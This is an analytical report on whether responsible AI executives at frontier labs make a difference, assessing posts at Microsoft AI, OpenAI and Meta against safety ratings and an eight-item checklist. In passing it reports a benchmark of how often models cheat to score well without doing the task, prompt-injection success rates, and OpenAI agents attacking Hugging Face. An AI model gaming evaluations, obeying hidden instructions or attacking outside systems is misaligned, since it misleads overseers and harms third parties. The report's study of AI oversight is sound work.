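Researchers get a fairer comparison when a law requires some companies to create a post and exempts similar companies just below a size threshold. Bank rules have such thresholds, but every frontier lab that has a responsible AI executive chose to appoint one. Even a legal requirement would leave some doubt about the post's effects, because a company that creates it only to comply may treat it as a nuisance.

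### Interviews with responsible AI staff

The best-known research inside technology companies relies on interviews. The three most notable studies were published before Anthropic released its first scaling policy in September 2023, so they describe an earlier period.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", people in Silicon Valley whose companies had made them responsible for ethics. To get anything done, these people had to make their case within the industry's own assumptions: that talented engineers can be trusted to judge for themselves, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. Pernell and colleagues describe something similar at banks, where risk officers gained influence by arguing in terms of profit.

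Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). The interviewees described companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press. They said nobody was clearly accountable for the results, and staff incentives often discouraged responsible AI work. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on how many people use a product has little reason to spend a month fixing a fault that affects few of them.

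In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found both kinds of decoupling: company policies didn't match practice, and practice didn't produce the intended results. Their interviewees struggled to get attention in companies focused on product launches, and to justify hard-to-measure work to managers who set numerical goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. As a result, people took a personal risk each time they raised a concern, and the risk was greatest for those from marginalised groups.

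Interviews can show how a programme fails, but not how often. Frustrated staff may be keener to talk, and the researchers could not check whether products were safer at companies where staff were happier. The studies also concentrate on staff who do the work, so they show less about what a vice president can achieve.

Some of what Ali and colleagues describe has clearly continued, since OpenAI and Meta have both broken up teams of this kind. Other conditions have changed, as labs now have written thresholds and some safety staff have legal whistleblower protection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting responsible AI policies, but that progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI. A company that adopts such a policy can still have all the problems that Ali and colleagues heard about.

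### Whether labs with such executives get better ratings

Outside ratings allow a rough comparison between labs. The most relevant is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition was still the latest on the institute's website in early December. For it, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and no company got more than a C+ overall.

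The table covers the five companies with a published frontier safety framework.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Grade for governance | Who handles severe risk under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | Responsible scaling officer, with the chief executive |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Safety Advisory Group, a committee that leaders can overrule |
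| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Councils, with no dedicated risk executive |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Chief AI officer, with a director of alignment and risk |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | "Risk owners" for individual risks, with no oversight body |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

In the table, only Anthropic and Meta have frameworks that name a risk executive below the chief executive. They average 1.99, compared with 1.65 for the other three companies. That gap means very little, because a randomly chosen pair of the five would have a 40% chance of averaging at least 1.99.

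A looser definition makes the evidence look stronger. OpenAI has a head of preparedness, and Tom Lue oversees frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, though neither post seems to appear in the company's framework. If both count, the companies with prominent executives take the top four of nine places, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times. But the five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places, which is equally unlikely, and answering a questionnaire is not a plausible way to make a model safer.

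Companies that disclose more tend to score better, and they may also be more likely to publicise an executive. The top four are wealthy American businesses that face lawsuits, journalists and demanding corporate customers, any of which could explain both the appointments and the better scores. Nine companies are too few to separate these possible causes.

The comparison is also slightly circular, because the experts received information on whether each company had a dedicated risk executive, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind appoint one. Having such an executive probably has little direct effect on the overall score. Risk governance is one of four indicators in one of six areas, so it would make up about 4% of the total if the experts weighted everything equally, though they were free to use their own weights.

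Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026, and its overall grade fell from C+ in the winter edition to C in the summer. He had been there only four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute had also added a panellist and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. A change in the grade, whether up or down, is therefore not evidence of how well he did the job.

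### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks, and its choice of indicators reflects its views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still run careful tests. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims, and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe.

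A high grade did not predict that a company would avoid serious incidents either. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment, and a month after evidence collection ended, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The written comments were more useful than the grade. The reviewers had noticed that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after the models had been broadly used inside the company, and the institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use began.

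Companies also rank differently from one rating to another. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores what developers disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM has a long-standing ethics board and, until May 2025, had Christina Montgomery as chief privacy and trust officer, so its score fits the idea that such posts help. But the index measures openness, and IBM has a commercial reason to be open with the businesses that buy its software.

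Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Another measures how often attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on that benchmark, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time.

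The contrast between Google's two results presumably doesn't reflect a difference in its executives' skill at each kind of safety. The results concern different models and different faults, and a company's overall programme may explain only a small part of either. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but a buyer comparing OpenAI with its rivals would still want a second set of tests.

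Microsoft isn't among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the index offers no way to judge Natasha Crampton's office or the vice president of responsible AI at Microsoft AI.

### What carries over to frontier labs

The bank findings on strength and reporting lines probably apply to AI labs too, because they depend on ordinary features of organisations, such as a chief executive's control over what the directors hear. The evidence therefore supports appointing a senior executive with staff and direct access to the board, but gives little support for the title alone.

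The risk that she will redefine her job also applies here. A frontier safety framework sets limits, and an executive can either try to stay well within them or treat them as the amount of risk the company is entitled to take. Competition gives her another reason to accept risk. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lets the company consider that its own model adds little to the danger its competitors already pose. That may be true in a given case, but every lab could make the same argument about the others. Anthropic has recognised this problem. When the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer.

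The size of the effects found in banks doesn't carry over to AI labs. Banks have measured their losses in money for generations, and hundreds of them went through the same crisis, which let researchers compare them. The law also gives large banks' risk officers a standing that responsible AI executives lack. And shareholders bear much of a bank's losses, which gives its directors a selfish reason to listen to the risk officer. The worst harms from a frontier model could fall mostly on outsiders.

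The research is a better guide to everyday harms than to catastrophes. Just as an employer can count its managers, a company can count how often its speech software misunderstands different groups of users and make someone responsible for improving the figure. For catastrophic risks, there may be nothing to count until it is too late. An executive could work for ten years without a disaster because she was good at the job, was lucky, or worked with models that weren't yet capable of causing one.

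A company could look for licensing in its own records. It could compare how many faults product teams found and reported themselves, per product launched, in the year before an appointment and the year after. If the teams report far fewer while the central reviewers find as many as before, the teams have probably started leaving safety to the new executive.

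## Three appointments assessed step by step

An outsider has to judge a particular appointment from documents and press reports about the post, because studies of hundreds of companies can't show whether any one appointment matters. The checklist below lists eight things to look for.

| Item | What would show it | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written mandate | A company document listing the holder's duties | A document giving those duties to someone else |
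| 2. Coverage of frontier models | A job description or press reports of work on the most capable models | A remit limited to other products |
| 3. Authority over release | A framework that names the post among those who must approve | A framework that leaves the decision to someone else |
| 4. Reporting line | The company or a reliable report names the manager | Evidence that the holder answers to someone else |
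| 5. Resources | Figures or reports on staff, money or computing power | Reports that the holder has no staff, or never got what the company promised |
| 6. Independence | A manager with no products to launch, or a rule that only the board can dismiss the holder | A manager who runs the products under review |
| 7. Published results | Test results that include failures | Outside tests that disagree with the company's |
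| 8. A known stop or change | A named product that the company delayed, withdrew or altered after a review | A product the company launched over the holder's objection |

Each item gets one of three scores: shown, contradicted or not public. "Not public" counts neither for nor against the appointment, since some companies never publish staff numbers for any team, and an executive who started last month has no record yet. Someone who finds nothing should be about as unsure afterwards as before.

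An item marked "shown" doesn't always count in the appointment's favor. Item 4 only establishes who the manager is, and item 6 covers whether that manager leaves the holder free to object. Both are on the list partly because the bank studies found that a risk officer's reporting line mattered more than the title.

It's best not to add up the scores, because an executive with a detailed mandate, a large staff and no say over releases would outscore one with a veto and little paperwork. Scores also depend on their sources for reliability. A company's own documents are good evidence of its rules, since the company sets those rules, but weaker evidence of its results.

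### The vice president of responsible AI at Microsoft AI

Microsoft has published almost nothing about this post. The division's advert for a director mentions a vice president of responsible AI, but no reliable public source seems to name the holder. An outsider should leave the name blank until Microsoft or an established news outlet confirms it, because a wrong name would mean assessing the wrong person's career.

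All eight items are therefore rated "not public" for the vice president. The advert is the closest thing to a mandate, but it describes the director's duties.

Mustafa Suleyman, the division's chief executive, reports directly to Satya Nadella and leads the development of Copilot, Bing and Edge (ITPro, *Who is Mustafa Suleyman?*). By August 2026, Ali Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). The vice president could report to either man. Both are in charge of building models or products, so the post would fail the independence item in either case.

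Natasha Crampton's Office of Responsible AI provides a check from outside the division. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how the company governs its internal projects, the office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". That would be strong protection if it means the directors set Crampton's pay and only they can dismiss her. It may mean only that her staff brief a board committee, an arrangement Microsoft has described elsewhere. The same account compares the office to a compass and says the Responsible AI Council, led by two senior executives, "has its hands on the steering wheel". This suggests that the office advises the executives, who make the decisions.

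Microsoft calls its structure a "hub-and-spoke model", in which central bodies set policy and people in the divisions carry it out. This makes it easy to credit the wrong person. Someone looking for Microsoft's head of responsible AI will soon find Crampton, or Sarah Bird, the chief product officer of responsible AI. Bird's team works across the whole company, according to Microsoft's *Sarah Bird* page, and she helped write the Responsible AI Standard, so her record is not evidence of what the division's vice president can do.

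Even for the division, it is unclear who has authority over release. In a December 2025 interview, Suleyman pledged that development would stop if AI systems began to threaten humanity, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. Few heads of AI companies have promised as much. But the reported pledge includes no test for when a system has become a threat, and it leaves that judgment to Suleyman alone. He also wants the division to release state-of-the-art models by 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. He would therefore have to stop a project on which his own success depends. Microsoft's written framework leaves the final decision to unnamed "Executive Officers" or their delegates.

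There is little evidence on resources. The web page carrying Suleyman's (2025) announcement of the team, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, listed five hiring areas for the division: pre-training, post-training, multimodal models, infrastructure and products. The list didn't include safety, but post-training staff often do safety work and the division has advertised for its responsible AI director, so the list doesn't contradict a claim of adequate staffing.

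Microsoft AI has published some results in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, which explains how it trained its reasoning model to be safe. Training penalised the model both for complying with unsafe requests and for refusing harmless ones, with penalties that depended on how much harm could follow. Penalising both makes sense, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Microsoft AI then compared the model with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on safety and helpfulness in each category of harm. Outsiders can learn something from the comparison, although Microsoft AI chose the rival and published the scores itself. Buyers can look for similar detail in the *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which opens with the advantages of buying models through Azure, such as unified billing.

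Testers also made a known change, a stricter filter on the division's first image generator. That change is weak evidence about the division's other products, such as the transcription, reasoning, code and voice models advertised on the website that carries Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft Code of Conduct doesn't alter any of these scores yet, because it governs the behaviour of future models.

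### Chloé Bakalar at OpenAI

Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025 after nearly six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist. She left in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026). OpenAI didn't announce her departure, and the press reported it on 11 August.

Her title became grander in press coverage. Free Press Journal called her the "AI ethics lead", The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) called her head of ethics, and Sina's *Open AI首席AI伦理官入职未满一年离职* (2026) called her "chief AI ethics officer" in Chinese. Free Press Journal reported that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, although a reader would expect a head or chief to have a department. Unless colleagues on other teams were working for her, being the only ethicist contradicts the resources item.

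The report also describes her subjects: ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI systems, and machine consciousness. The first covers OpenAI's main models, so item 2 is shown. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. Unless he had designated Bakalar, which seems unlikely, she could not stop a release, so the authority item is contradicted as well.

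The other five items are not public. Her departure doesn't change how we assess them, because someone can change several products in 11 months and then leave for a better job or family reasons. Her reason for leaving doesn't seem to be public either.

Sina reported that OpenAI confirmed the departure and said ethics is not the job of one person or team, since several teams have ethical considerations built into their work. If that is right, losing Bakalar did little damage to OpenAI's ethics work, but hiring her had also done little to improve it, and the company deserved little credit for the appointment. OpenAI had no replacement when the news broke. A company that has spread the work among its teams could easily name the people who took over her three subjects.

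Two other senior people left at about the same time. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, went in July during a reorganisation that brought safety and research teams closer together. Free Press Journal linked his exit to the reorganisation, not to any stated disagreement about safety. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, announced his departure the same month after nearly nine years and said he had no single reason for leaving. Staff at frontier labs change jobs often, so to judge whether the three exits were a shared protest, an outsider would need to know how many people in comparable posts left other departments.

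OpenAI said it reorganised because its safety work needed a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. In saying so, it came close to admitting that the role had been too indirect while Bakalar was there. Safety staff may now have more influence than she did, or they may have moved under managers who want to turn the research into products. A document naming the safety staff who take part in launch decisions would help an outsider tell which.

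### Dawn Song at Meta

Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the most cited researchers in computer security. In June 2026 she became vice president of AI research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that develops Meta's most advanced models. Her work overlaps with a responsible AI executive's, although her title contains neither "responsible" nor "ethics". TechRadar's *Pour la nouvelle patronne de la recherche en IA chez Meta* reports that her work covers safety, security and AI research, so item 2 is shown.

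There is also evidence for the resources item, though no figures. Song brought several colleagues to Meta from Virtue AI, including Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, with whom she had founded the start-up. According to Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, Virtue AI specialised in automated red-teaming of AI agents and in guardrails that restrain agents while they run. Bakalar apparently had nobody, whereas an executive who arrives with people who already know how to attack an AI system can start testing in her first week.

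Song reports directly to Nat Friedman, whom Wallstreetcn describes as the head of Superintelligence Labs. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session*, relying on an internal memo that Axios obtained, puts the three founders in FAIR, Meta's older research lab. Both accounts could be right, since Meta made FAIR part of Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

If Friedman runs the unit that builds the models, that contradicts the independence item. Song's own job is also a difficulty, because the EU's Code of Practice says the executive who monitors severe risks must not also be responsible for research, and she is a vice president of research. Her Berkeley group recently introduced Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 industries that tests whether agents can do work people would pay for. Hale (2026) reported in *'The goal is not to replace humans'* that she sees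 "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier. Meta may well expect her to make its agents both more capable and safer. Many good engineers do both, but Meta would need someone else to check the result.

Song has no public written mandate and no publicly known authority over releases. In the memo, Meta said that keeping its systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational", which is a value statement. Meta's frontier safety framework doesn't mention her title, but it was already in force when she arrived, so the omission doesn't show that she lacks a role. Nothing public connects her with a launch that Meta delayed or changed, but she had been there for less than six months by early December.

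Meta also had commercial reasons for the hire. Social Media Today's *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* argued that better testing would reassure business partners and regulators and help Meta earn back what it spends on AI. The timing supports this. The export control order against Anthropic, which followed official concern about its models' hacking abilities, had just shown how a security problem might damage a lab's business. These motives don't make the hire less useful, but they suggest where Meta will use it. Security researchers are good at stopping attackers from hijacking an agent, but they have less to offer when a chatbot works as designed and still makes a lonely teenager feel worse.

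### The scores side by side

The division has its own column because so little is known about its vice president. The column describes a whole organisation's arrangements, so it isn't a fair comparison with Bakalar or Song.

| Item | Microsoft AI, vice president | Microsoft AI, division | Bakalar | Song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Not public | Shown | Not public | Not public |
| Coverage of frontier models | Not public | Shown | Shown | Shown |
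| Authority over release | Not public | Not public | Contradicted | Not public |
| Reporting line | Not public | Shown | Not public | Shown |
| Resources | Not public | Not public | Contradicted | Shown |
| Independence | Not public | Shown, for the central reviewers | Not public | Contradicted |
| Published results | Not public | Shown | Not public | Not public |
| A known stop or change | Not public | Shown | Not public | Not public |

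None of the three posts has documented authority over releases. On the public evidence, Song has more means to do her job than the others, but she is also closer to the people whose models need checking. Someone who read only the titles would probably have rated Bakalar's post highest for responsibility and Song's lowest.

### How far an appointment should move a judgement

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 40% chance that a lab's governance binds, meaning that its rules and reviewers can stop a release its leaders want. The lab then appoints a responsible AI executive. The standard way to update the estimate is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the appointment by how many times more likely the appointment is if governance binds than if it doesn't.

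The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Of 1,000 labs, 400 have binding governance. Among those 400, 90% would appoint a responsible AI executive, compared with 70% of the others. Half of the labs with binding governance would publicly stop a release at some point, compared with 5% of the others, so a stop is ten times as likely under binding governance.

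| Labs that remain | Binding | Other | Share that are binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Those that appoint an executive | 360 | 420 | 46% |
| Those that also publicly stop a release | 180 | 21 | 90% |

The appointment raises the estimate by only six percentage points because most labs of either kind would make it. The investor starts with odds of 2 to 3. The appointment is about 1.3 times as likely (90/70) at a binding lab, which brings the odds to 6 to 7. The stopped release multiplies the odds by ten, to 60 to 7, or about 90%. The stopped release alone would have raised the estimate to 87%.

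With these figures, the absence of an appointment is more informative than an appointment. Only 40 binding labs and 180 others would go without an executive, so the estimate for such a lab falls from 40% to 18%. The lower estimate applies only if the investor knows that the post doesn't exist. If the company just hasn't published its organisation chart, the estimate should stay at 40%.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who begins at 10% reaches 12.5% after the appointment and 59% after the stop, so she can weigh every piece of evidence as the investor does and still disagree with him about the lab.

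The 90% figure also assumes that the two signs are independent, meaning that among both binding and non-binding labs, those with an executive are no more likely to stop a release than those without one. This may well be false, because a lab that cares mainly about its image might both appoint an executive and arrange a well-publicised stop. Suppose that the 30 non-binding labs, out of 600, that stop a release have all appointed an executive. The investor's group then includes all 30 instead of 21, and the estimate drops from 90% to 86%.

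A staged stop weakens the evidence more. A company could announce that it was holding back a model for safety when the model was late, unprofitable or never meant for release. If another 20% of the non-binding labs would do this, and outsiders couldn't tell, 105 of them would appear to have stopped a release, compared with 180 binding labs, and the estimate would be 63%. If staged stops became so common that both kinds of lab announced stops equally often, a stop would provide no evidence and the estimate would return to 46%.

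Stops made for mixed reasons fall in between. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably real, but the company also had commercial reasons to wait, so a ratio of ten would be too high. With a ratio of three, a lab that had also appointed an executive would reach 72%.

The checklist helps in choosing these ratios. Far fewer labs would recruit a whole testing team, as Meta did, than would create a title. If 60% of binding labs and 30% of others would recruit such a team, the estimate rises from 40% to 57%. If, among labs that appoint someone, 30% of the binding ones and 45% of the others lose that person within a year, a quick departure lowers the estimate to 36%, slightly below where it began. An outsider who disagrees with one of these percentages can identify it and substitute another.

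### Questions to put to the companies

The same reasoning helps in choosing questions. "Is safety your priority?" is useless because every company would answer yes. The best questions are ones that only a company with binding governance can answer easily, such as "Which product did a reviewer delay, and when?"

In October 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for kill switches in AI systems, a legal duty to report incidents and inform victims, and evaluation of new AI by independent government bodies, according to ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*. Nadella wrote that a model provider's assurances don't relieve its customers of responsibility, and called for systems that independent auditors can examine. An outsider can ask whether Microsoft AI already does voluntarily what Smith wants the law to require.

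For Microsoft AI:

- Who is the vice president of responsible AI, and does that person answer to Suleyman, Farhadi, Crampton or someone else?
- Is the vice president one of the delegates who can approve a frontier model?
- Who can switch off a model that customers are already using, and when did staff last rehearse it?
- Did a government institute test MAI-Thinking-1 before its first customers got it, and can the institute publish what it found?
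- Who besides Suleyman could invoke his pledge to stop development?

For OpenAI:

- Who took over each of Bakalar's three subjects, and how much of their time do they spend on it?
- Which product or model did OpenAI change on her advice?
- Is she free to discuss her work and her reasons for leaving?
- Since the reorganisation, which member of the safety staff has to agree before a launch?

For Meta:

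- Does Song's team test every frontier model, and does it start before Meta sets the launch date?
- What happens if she thinks an agent is unsafe and Friedman wants to release it?
- Can her team publish results that embarrass Meta, as it could at Berkeley?
- Does any of her pay depend on how many people use the agents she tests?
- Does Virtue AI still test other companies' systems, and if so, who keeps their weaknesses confidential from Meta?

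A company may decline to answer some of these questions for good reasons, such as protecting an employee's privacy or a model's security. The item then stays "not public". Recording the question and the date is useful because, if the company refuses again a year later, the post being new is a less plausible explanation.
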